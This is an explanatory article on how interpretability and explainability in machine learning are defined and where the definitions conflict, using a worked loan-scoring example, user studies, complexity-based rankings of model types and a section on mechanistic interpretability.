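# Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning: What the Two Terms Mean and Where Their Definitions Conflict

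## Models, black boxes and the two questions people ask of them

Interpretability and explainability are two properties that people look for in machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past data how to predict or decide. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can follow how it works. It is explainable if someone can give an account of its workings, or of a decision it produced, to a person who wants one. Lenders, hospitals and courts act on the output of such models, so both properties matter outside computer science. Researchers disagree on how the two properties differ, and many use the words as synonyms.

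### From inputs to an output

A model turns inputs into an output using parameters, which are numbers that determine how much each input counts and in which direction. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the known outcomes of past cases reasonably well. The trained model then runs on new cases.

The linear model is one of the simplest kinds. In the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) write it as a baseline plus a sum of inputs, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The sign of a coefficient shows whether the input raises or lowers the output, and its size shows how strongly.

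An invented lender will serve as an example. It scores each applicant with two inputs and three parameters:

z = −1 + 0.5 × (income in tens of thousands) − 1.5 × (missed payments)

It then converts z into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^−z), where e is about 2.718. The result is always between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 50%, and the lender approves at 50% or more, so it approves whenever z is 0 or above.

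Take an applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments. Income adds 0.5 × 4 = 2, the missed payments take away 3, and the baseline takes away 1, which leaves z = −2. The probability comes to 1/(1 + e²), about 12%, and the lender refuses. With the same income and a better payment record the result would have been different:

| Missed payments | z | Probability of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
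| 0 | 1 | 73% | approve |
| 1 | −0.5 | 38% | refuse |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | refuse |

Each missed payment lowers z by 1.5, but the drop in probability varies. For this applicant, the first missed payment lowers the probability by 35 percentage points and the second by 26. For every applicant, an extra 30,000 of income offsets one missed payment. Anyone with a calculator can work this out and check any of the lender's decisions. A model that people can understand as it stands, without a separate explanation, is called a transparent model.

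The coefficients describe how the formula treats applicants, not why people repay loans. Mumuni and Mumuni add that when inputs are correlated, as income and missed payments may well be, the coefficients are no longer a good guide to what each input contributes.

Now suppose that a neural network with many thousands of weights (its parameters) refuses the same person. Each unit in the network works much like the lender's formula. It adds up weighted numbers, passes the sum through a curve and feeds the result to units in the next layer. No single step is harder than the arithmetic above, but there are far too many steps to follow, and after the first layer the numbers no longer stand for recognisable things such as income or a missed payment. Working networks are often much larger. A survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), also called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence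 (XAI)*, describes networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters.

### Too complicated, or secret

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary.

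The two lending models show why it matters whether a model is a black box because it is secret or because it is complex. If the lender kept its three-number formula secret, the formula would be a black box to the applicant, but the applicant could understand it as soon as it was disclosed. Publishing every weight of the network would not help the refused applicant, because the network would still be too complex to understand.

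Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its score uses more than 130 factors. Based on the tool's documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. Experts designed it around surveys, without a machine-learning algorithm, so a black box need not be a neural network or even a product of machine learning.

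*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines a black-box model as one that is "temporarily or persistently" non-interpretable, so a model can stop being a black box. Its counterpart, the "glass-box" model, is one that developers and domain experts can understand directly. This definition does not require that a loan applicant, who is neither, be able to understand the model. Models can also fall between these extremes. Rudin describes a spectrum that runs from models in which a person can see how all the variables act together to models with only a light constraint on their form, such as a rule that the output must rise whenever a certain input rises.

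### How does it work, and why did it refuse this person?

Someone who asks about the lender's model may want to know how it works for applicants in general, including which factors it uses and how much weight each carries. A rejected applicant may instead want to know why they were refused. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a framework for generating explanations, opens with a rejected borrower who wants to know the reason, whether the decision was fair, and what would change it. A developer looking for errors or an auditor checking for discrimination is more likely to start with the model as a whole.

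For the lender's formula, both questions can be answered with the same line of arithmetic. With the applicant's figures filled in, it shows that the application was refused because the missed payments subtracted 3 and the income added only 2. With the network, an analyst could answer one question without being able to answer the other. The analyst could run the application again with no missed payments, see the refusal change to an approval, and tell the applicant so. That would be a true and useful answer about this one refusal, but the analyst would still not know how the weights produced it.

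Many authors use interpretability for how a model works and explainability for why it made a decision. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) make almost exactly this distinction in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) do the same in *Unboxing the Black Box*, shortening the two questions to "how?" and "why?", but they concede that no definitions are universally accepted.

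People disagree about how to use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability." For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues asked 15 practitioners and academic researchers who work with language software to define both. Seven thought the words interchangeable, yet ten tied explainability to a model's outputs and ten tied interpretability to its internals. Since seven and ten add up to more than 15, at least two people who thought the words interchangeable still linked explainability with outputs. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how the whole field uses the words, but they suggest a common tendency rather than a fixed rule. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a difference between the terms but say they will use them loosely and interchangeably, as is common practice.

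From here on, interpretability means how well a person can follow a model's workings, and explainability means whether anyone can give someone an account of its workings or decisions. These definitions don't apply where we discuss a named author's own definition. Explainability here is a little broader than the "why?" question because it also includes accounts of the whole model.

### Global and local, built-in and post-hoc

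A global account describes a model's behaviour in general, such as "One missed payment weighs as much as 30,000 of income" for the lender's formula. A local account deals with a single output, such as "Your two missed payments outweighed your income." *Position* (2026), a paper on explainable AI and causality, classes "How can I change my loan rejection?" as a question about a particular decision, not about the model.

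Moving between global and local explanations of the formula is easy because its coefficients are the same for everybody. A network, however, might count missed payments heavily against applicants with low incomes and barely against those with high incomes, so a local explanation that is true of one applicant would be wrong about another. For complicated models, "global" often also means something weaker. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes global methods as focusing on datasets. A summary of that kind might show that missed payments mattered a great deal across last year's applicants, which could be true on average but wrong about many of them.

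Accounts also differ in where they come from. With a transparent model the understanding is built in, because people can read the model that makes the decision. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, usually from a separate method. The analyst who reran the application with a cleaner payment record produced a counterfactual explanation, a post-hoc explanation that states a small change to the input that would have reversed the output. Rudin's example is a borrower who is told that 1,000 dollars less debt would have secured the loan. She adds that the smallest change may differ from person to person. The lender's refused applicant could reach approval with a clean record, with 40,000 more in income, or with one fewer missed payment and 10,000 more in income. Which of these is smallest depends on the applicant's life, and the model contains no information about that.

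Another post-hoc method is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box, and study that instead. All 15 practitioners whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used post-hoc techniques in which they changed the input to see how the output changed, and 11 said their methods did not fully meet their needs. Mumuni and Mumuni, who class most techniques in the field as post-hoc, note that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output.

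Some methods fall between the two. Designers can train a complicated model from the start to compute recognisable concepts as a step towards its prediction. Mumuni and Mumuni call such methods ante-hoc and distinguish them from models simple enough to understand without this help.

The division between built-in understanding and post-hoc explanation does not always match the division between "how does it work?" and "why this decision?". In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers take a trained neural network apart and try to translate its inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. They want to learn how the model works, but they start after training, on a model that nobody designed to be readable, so Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify the work as post-hoc.

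### How "explainable AI" became the name of a field

People wanted machines they could understand before today's terms for the idea came into use. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) follows earlier authors in tracing the idea to John McCarthy's proposals of 1958. In the 1970s researchers began to build expert systems, programs that applied knowledge written down by specialists, often as rules. Some of these, including Mycin, which diagnosed illnesses, could report how they had reached a conclusion. Mycin's developers added this feature because doctors would not accept a diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature, finds precedents in that period for much of the present enthusiasm for AI, and argues that today's researchers have a lot to learn from it.

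*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that early systems could print a trace of their logical steps, but a summary of their inner workings often failed to give users the understanding they needed. The systems also broke down too easily when faced with real-world complexity. Learned models such as random forests and deep neural networks later performed far better but were opaque.

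The abbreviation XAI appeared before most of that happened. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, described a computer game that trained US Army officers to command a company of light infantry. After a mission, the player could click on a simulated soldier and ask what its platoon was doing. The designers worried that players would otherwise think their orders had no effect, or would blame the software for their own mistakes. Programmers had written the soldiers' tasks by hand, so the first system called XAI did not involve opaque learned models.

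The name spread through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, is dated 10 August 2016, and the four-year programme began in May 2017. Gunning's slides presenting the programme, from November 2017, list questions a user might have. "Why did you do that?" concerns a single decision, while "When do you fail?" concerns the system in general, so the programme took on both kinds of question from the beginning. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" to reflect its aim of making systems understandable through effective explanations, and its interest in the psychology of explanation. DARPA treated interpretability as one way to achieve explainable AI, and interpretable models were one of the programme's three technical strategies. Another was to experiment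 on a black box from outside and infer an approximate, explainable model of it.

Publications followed quickly. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched the Scopus database and found that interest in interpretable models was long-standing, but that interest in techniques for explaining AI spread through the research community only from 2017. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found 2 publications for 2017, 22 for 2018, 934 for 2022 and 1,963 for 2024.

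Such counts depend heavily on the search terms. For 2024, the same authors found only 64 publications under "interpretable artificial intelligence" but 960 under "interpretable machine learning". *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,097 papers for 2025 alone, using a looser search for papers that mention both "machine learning" and "interpretable". Searches can easily miss older work. Rudin dates the field to the early 1990s at the latest and notes that many papers on interpretable models have neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title.

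## Interpretability: whether a person can follow how a model works

Researchers need a definition they can apply to judge whether one model is more interpretable than another, and authors often quote one of three. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". The computer scientist Tim Miller defines it as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Been Kim and other colleagues had defined it in 2016 as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result.

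### What each definition describes

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition describes the system, or whoever presents it, and does not require any particular listener to have understood. It is also the broadest definition. A black box with a good post-hoc explanation would satisfy it, so it covers much of what this report calls explainability.

Miller's definition describes a person's understanding of a single decision. An experimenter could test that understanding by asking people what caused a refusal, but would need to know the correct answer to grade their responses. A line of arithmetic gives that answer for the lender's formula, but nobody knows it for the neural network, so the definition is hardest to apply to the models that people most want to test.

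Kim's 2016 definition also describes the person, and it is the easiest to measure. An experimenter who doesn't know how the model works can show someone an application, ask what the model will decide, and compare the guess with the decision. But people can predict a model they do not understand. Suppose the lender's network refuses everyone with two or more missed payments. A clerk who has watched it handle fifty applications might predict all those refusals without knowing anything about the weights.

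People can also see a model's whole formula and still predict its output badly. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) reports a user study in which people were shown the coefficients of logistic models, which include the lender's formula, or of linearised alternatives, and were asked how the output would change. They judged the direction of the change slightly better with the linearised models, and its size far better. Only one participant found the logistic models the easiest to use, while most said that neither kind was easy. The lender's formula has the same difficulty, since equal steps in z do not produce equal steps in probability.

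Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that much research on interpretability relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted tests of interpretability into three kinds. In an application-grounded test, experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simplified task. In forward simulation, for example, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. In a functionally-grounded test, researchers score the model without human participants, using a stand-in for interpretability such as how few inputs the model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

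### Lipton's two notions of interpretability

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that no single definition could fit the way researchers used the word. Researchers called models interpretable without defining the term, and their reasons for wanting interpretability differed and sometimes conflicted. But across those reasons, he found that people ask for interpretability when training optimises something other than what they want from the model.

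One of his examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had kept them alive. A test on past records would not have revealed the problem, but someone who could follow the model might have noticed it.

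Lipton divides interpretability into two competing notions, transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc interpretation ("what else can the model tell me?"). He uses the human brain to show that a system can meet one standard and fail the other. People are interpretable by the post-hoc standard because they explain their decisions in words, but they are black boxes by the standard of transparency because nobody can trace the process in the brain that produced a decision. The process that produces a decision may even be separate from the one that produces the explanation.

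Transparency corresponds to interpretability as defined here. Lipton finds three kinds of it, which concern the whole model, its parts and its training. (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later altered the scheme; the senses that follow are Lipton's own.)

**Simulatability** means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. A decision tree shows that this has two sides. In a full tree of depth 10, every case passes through ten yes-or-no tests. The tree has one test at the top, two at the next level, four at the next, and so on:

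1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 tests

To process one application, a clerk carries out only ten of the tree's tests, which takes a minute or two. An auditor who wants to know how the tree treats applicants in general has to read all 1,023 tests and compare 1,024 endpoints. Lipton suggests that simulatability may need two subtypes, one for the size of the whole model and one for the work of a single prediction. This tree does well on the work of a single prediction but badly on size. "Reasonable time" is also subjective, although Lipton thinks the limits of human thought confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude.

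**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A test in a decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a linear model's weight might stand for the strength of an association. Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs are not decomposable. Lipton warns that even when a linear model's inputs are familiar, its weights can change with the choice of inputs. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

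Some invented figures show how the sign can change. Among 2,000 people, vaccination lowers everyone's risk of flu by 4 percentage points, but old people have a higher risk to begin with and are much more likely to get the vaccine:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 people, 16% catch flu | 200 people, 20% catch flu |
| Young | 200 people, 2% catch flu | 800 people, 6% catch flu |
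| Everyone | 1,000 people, 13.2% catch flu | 1,000 people, 8.8% catch flu |

A linear model with vaccination as its only input fits the bottom row and gives vaccination a weight of +4.4 points. A reader who considered only this weight would conclude that the vaccine gives people flu. When age is added as an input, the weight becomes −4 points. Neither model contains an error, and the weight has a precise meaning in each, but that meaning depends on the model's other inputs.

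**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the procedure that trains the model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on unseen data. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and Lipton writes that researchers do not understand why the methods for training them work as well as they do. However, a guarantee about training does not make the resulting model readable, since nobody could work through a linear model with 50,000 inputs by hand.

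Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also argues that deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, whose meaning is plain. Linear models often need heavily reworked inputs to predict as well, which makes the models less decomposable. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, but even its models rework some inputs, such as the debt ratio, into ranges, each with its own yes-or-no indicator.

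It is therefore wrong to say in general that linear models are interpretable and networks are not. Given the same few familiar inputs, though, a linear model is still far easier to work through than a network with thousands of weights. Under Rudin's definition, which ties interpretability to constraints suited to a particular domain, interpretability is also not a fixed property of a model type. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say first in which sense.

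### What people do when they can see inside a model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) start from the view that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. An experimenter can change the number of inputs, or show or hide the coefficients, and then measure what people manage to do. The researchers ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 lay people and published the work in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

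Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the coefficients, such as 350,000 dollars per bathroom and 1,000 dollars per square foot, and others saw only the predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model looked to them.

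The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. For each of twelve apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-input model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, while those who could see all eight coefficients were worst, behind even those who saw none. The team found this last pattern only when they went back over the data, but the second experiment showed it too.

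People shown the simple model did not follow its predictions more closely than people shown the eight-input black box, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better to accept the prediction than to adjust it.

The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a model's mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models added 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms, which made their estimates too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this overestimate less than people with a black box. The other was a real apartment with a milder mismatch, one bedroom and two bathrooms. Both groups departed from the model's estimate by about the same amount, but the people who could see the coefficients were further from the true price.

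The next three experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did visible coefficients hinder correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original design | yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median | yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimate before seeing any model | no |
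| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the displayed numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, and that people who had just reproduced the model's inflated price then kept their own estimates close to it. The results of the third and fourth experiments fit that account. The researchers had used the coefficients to design the unusual apartments, because the large weight on bathrooms quickly showed them where the model would fail. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The coefficients therefore helped the researchers, who were looking for flaws and had time to think, but hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another.

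*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) argues that the results cannot be generalised, because predicting a linear model's output takes only simple multiplication and current models are far more complex. This is a good reason to doubt that showing people the inside of a large network would help them simulate it. The objection is weaker against the finding about mistakes, since people missed them even when the model was simple enough to work out by multiplication.

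The second experiment is a replication by the same team, but other researchers have tested related questions with different tasks. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. About half saw graphs of how each of the model's six inputs affected its prediction. The graphs did not significantly change whether people chose to use the model or how accurate they were. Letting people adjust the predictions did make them more willing to use the model, replicating a 2018 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) measured how far people moved their own estimates towards an AI's. Telling them the correct answers afterwards had the largest and most reliable effect, while the effect of interpretability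 was modest and depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

These two studies measured whether people accept a model, not whether they can follow it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) directly tested whether people could follow models that classified written reviews. Seeing the coefficients of a logistic regression raised people's accuracy at predicting its classifications by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Such a model typically has a weight for every word in its vocabulary, so the result fits Lipton's point about size. The coefficients did help people edit a review to lower the model's confidence, because they showed which words to change even though people could not add up all the weights.

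Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*. They taught 186 people, nearly all without military experience, to classify vehicles approaching a checkpoint as civilian or hostile. Each person learned one of three models. The first, a sparse tree, starts with the number of occupants and classifies a vehicle with several as civilian. If the driver is alone, it then checks the vehicle's speed and classifies the vehicle as hostile unless it is slowing down. It checks for other signs of a threat only when a lone driver slows down. The second, a complete tree, always checks all three cues. The third is a table that lists the risk for each of the eight combinations of cues. All three models give the same classification in every case.

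People learned the sparse tree in a median of 47 trials, compared with 52.5 for the complete tree and 50.5 for the table. They misapplied it in about 10% of trials, compared with about 13% for the other two. In a surprise memory test, 94% of those who had learned the sparse tree reproduced it perfectly, compared with 79% for the complete tree and 48% for the table. Keller and colleagues describe the effects as large, but their pairwise comparisons of learning and errors range from small to medium-large. Since the three models give the same answer for every vehicle, the differences must come from how each model is laid out, which shows that people can find one model easier to follow than another that computes the same thing.

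Nobody has settled which layout works best in general. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) notes that some user studies found linear models more helpful and others found rules more helpful. It proposes a simulated user that chooses a reasoning strategy by weighing the chance of being right against the time it takes. This simulated user matched real participants' answers better than simpler ones did. If people reason this way, how well they follow a model depends partly on how much effort they think the task is worth.

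### Ranking models by how hard it is to answer questions about them

Experiments with people are slow, and their results depend on the task. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that needs no participants: how hard it is for a computer to answer a question that someone might ask about a model's decision. If the question is harder to answer for one type of model than for another, the first type counts as less interpretable with respect to that question.

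They consider only models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. A simplified version of the lender's formula illustrates the questions. It starts at −1, adds 2 for a steady job and 1 for owning a home, subtracts 3 for any missed payment, and approves the loan if the total is 0 or more. An applicant with a job, no home and a missed payment scores −1 + 2 − 3 = −2, so the lender refuses the loan.

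- *Minimum change required* asks for the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse the decision. Here it is one: without the missed payment, the total would be 1.
- *Minimum sufficient reason* asks for the smallest set of the applicant's inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. The missed payment alone is enough, because even with a job and a home the total would be −1.
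- *Check sufficient reason* asks only whether a proposed set of inputs does guarantee the decision. The lack of a home does not, since an applicant with a job and no missed payments gets the loan without one.
- *Count completions* fixes some of the inputs and asks how many combinations of the rest lead to approval. With a job fixed, two of the four combinations do, namely the two without a missed payment.

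With three inputs, anyone can check all eight combinations. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰, so what matters is whether a shortcut exists. Barceló and colleagues compared linear models, basic neural networks and a family of diagrams that includes decision trees:

| Question | Trees and diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | easy | easy | NP-complete |
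| Check sufficient reason | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means that a computer can find the answer in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time. The same is true of counterexamples for a coNP-complete question. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are harder still, and that #P-complete questions, which involve counting solutions, are the hardest of the four.

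A computer can find the minimum change quickly for a linear model because each input moves the total by a fixed amount. It ranks the inputs by how far flipping each one would move the total towards the opposite decision, then flips them in that order until the decision changes. No such ranking exists for a network, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Ranking the inputs doesn't help with counting, even for a linear model, because the computer has to find out how many combinations of weights add up to a large enough total. The computer can still approximate the count quickly for a linear model, which under standard assumptions is impossible for networks.

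Trees therefore rank above networks on all four questions, and linear models rank above networks on every question except exact counting, where the two tie. This agrees with what most researchers already believed. Neither trees nor linear models rank higher overall, since linear models are better for finding the smallest sufficient reason and trees are better for counting. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the ranking to questions of the form "would the lender still have refused even if these inputs had been different?" and again finds them easier to answer for trees and linear models than for networks.

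Barceló and colleagues also compared networks with each other, using a finer measure of difficulty. Under certain restrictions on the weights, finding the minimum change is harder for a network with 36 layers than for one with 6. This result depends on an unproved assumption about the finer measure. The rest of the ranking also relies on unproved beliefs, such as P ≠ NP, though these are widely held.

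Barceló and colleagues do not present their ranking as the definitive notion of interpretability, and they acknowledge that it depends on the choice of questions and considers only the worst case. It also measures work for a computer, and only how that work grows with the size of the model. The tree with 1,023 tests belongs to an easy class, although no auditor could take it in, while a network with five yes-or-no inputs belongs to a hard class, although anyone could list its 32 possible cases on a sheet of paper. Lipton's objection about size therefore still stands. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the ranking is a functionally-grounded test, and it would take experiments with people to show that it predicts what people can follow.

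### Reverse-engineering a trained network

Many researchers now use "interpretability" for work on models that would fail every test of transparency above. An example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's inner computations. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this work from building models that are interpretable by design, such as small decision trees, and from explaining why a network made one particular decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a network solves a whole class of problems, including cases that were not in its training data.

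The review also defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Like Kim's 2016 definition, this one uses prediction as a test, but it requires the prediction to come from knowledge of the network's mechanisms. The clerk who learned to predict the lender's network by watching fifty applications would meet Kim's definition for those cases but not the review's.

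Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms a network learns from it, so researchers have to discover those mechanisms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes neural networks as "grown" rather than built. It compares discovering their mechanisms to a natural science, in which researchers observe a network, form conjectures about it and try to refute them.

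Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering in three steps. Researchers break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the hypothesis. If it fails, they revise it or divide the network differently.

The first step is already difficult because a network's most obvious parts are its individual units, or neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so giving it one meaning would be wrong. In Lipton's terms, the network is not decomposable into the units its designers gave it. Researchers therefore look for other ways to divide it. One is sparse dictionary learning, which describes the network's activity as combinations of patterns from a large set, with only a few active at once. Researchers hope that each pattern will have a single meaning.

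A small network trained on modular addition shows what a complete explanation of a model can look like. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which in effect treats the numbers as rotations around a circle, and researchers recognised this only after it had been trained. A person can follow the method once someone has described it, even though nobody designed the network to be readable and describing the method changed none of its weights. In this sense, interpretability depends on what researchers have found out about a model as well as on how simple it is.

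Some researchers start with a concept that people already have and search the network for a part that corresponds to it. Sharkey and colleagues count this as mechanistic interpretability but distinguish it from reverse engineering, because a network may rely on concepts that no person would think to look for.

The community has not settled what makes an account "mechanistic". According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the term first came up in work on vision models, while a separate community studying language software pursued similar goals and was mostly unaware of it. They add that academic researchers have not widely adopted the word. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that people use it inconsistently, sometimes for cultural rather than technical reasons. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field is guided by the belief that neural networks have a mechanistic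 description that people can understand and that careful experiment can uncover, but notes that the field has no shared formal definition of such a description. Without one, researchers who agree on the results of every experiment on a network could still disagree about whether anyone has understood it.

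## Explainability: whether an account of a model can be given

Few of the people a model affects will study how it works. Someone who is refused a loan relies on another person's account of the model, so explainability depends on what that account must contain and how accurate it must be. Researchers disagree about both, and some think nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions, even with an explanation.

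### What an explanation has to contain

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker. It must be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. If a neural network decides on loans, a printout of its weights would be accurate but no applicant could understand it, while "We considered your whole financial profile" is easy to understand but conveys almost nothing about the decision. How much people can take in depends on their time and expertise. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while someone handling a loan application may prefer a fuller one.

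*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an explanation more narrowly, as the collection of features that contributed to the decision in one example. The features must come from a domain people can make sense of, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. An account of the whole model would not be an explanation under this definition.

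Applying this definition requires deciding what "contributed" means. Sensitivity analysis, one method that Montavon and colleagues describe, squares the rate at which the output changes with each input. For the lender's score z, that gives 0.5² = 0.25 for income and 1.5² = 2.25 for missed payments. These numbers are the same for every applicant, including those who got their loans. They measure how sensitive the score is to each input, but they don't explain why this applicant scored −2.

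Another method, Taylor decomposition, does account for the score. It starts from a reference case that scores exactly 0, takes the difference between the applicant and the reference on each input, and multiplies it by that input's coefficient. Many different cases score 0, however, and the result depends on which one the analyst picks. For the applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments:

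| Reference case | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 20,000, no missed payments | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Earns 50,000, one missed payment | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

Both rows are correct. The applicant's income helped compared with the first person and hurt compared with the second, so "Your income counted against you" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the comparison.

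Miller (2017) argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative. Suppose the applicant has a colleague who also missed two payments but earns 80,000. The colleague scores −1 + 4 − 3 = 0, so the lender approves the loan. Income explains why the colleague got a loan and the applicant didn't. If the applicant is instead compared with someone who has the same income and a clean record, the explanation is the missed payments.

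Miller also found that explanations are selective. People rarely want the complete cause of an event and usually settle on one or two causes, with some bias in the choice. Explanations are also social, because the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to believe already. Finally, people find statistics unsatisfying without a cause. For example, a loan applicant who hears that most borrowers with two missed payments default will want to know why they do.

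A satisfying explanation may tell the listener little about the model. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) therefore judge an explanation by its interpretability, which is whether people can understand it, and its completeness, which is greater the more situations it lets them anticipate. Anyone with access to a network can explain it completely by listing all its parameters and operations. But people could not understand such a list for ResNet, a widely used image classifier with about 50 million parameters that performs about ten billion operations on each image. Because more complete explanations tend to be harder to understand, Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to test how an explanation method performs at every level of detail, from the simplest description to the most complete.

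In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) use "completeness" for how generally an explanation applies and "soundness" for how accurate it is about a particular case. "Missed payments lower your score" applies to every applicant but is vaguer than "your two missed payments took 3 points off your score," which concerns only one person. They also define explainability as a process that produces understanding in particular people, so a lender's letter doesn't explain a decision if the applicant can't follow it, even if the letter is correct.

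### Three answers for the refused applicant

The lender could disclose its formula, which is accurate, complete and, unlike the network's weights, short enough to follow. But the formula does not single out particular reasons for a decision or give the applicant a comparison.

The lender could instead name the largest contribution: "Your missed payments lowered your score the most." This statement is selective and close to what Montavon and colleagues call an explanation, although a full one would also list income. It would hardly help anyone predict another decision, and it does not state the comparison.

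A third answer is "With no missed payments, we would have approved your loan." This is true, because without them z would have been 1 and the probability of repayment about 73%. The answer is contrastive and selective, as Miller says people expect explanations to be, and it also gives the outcome of one other case.

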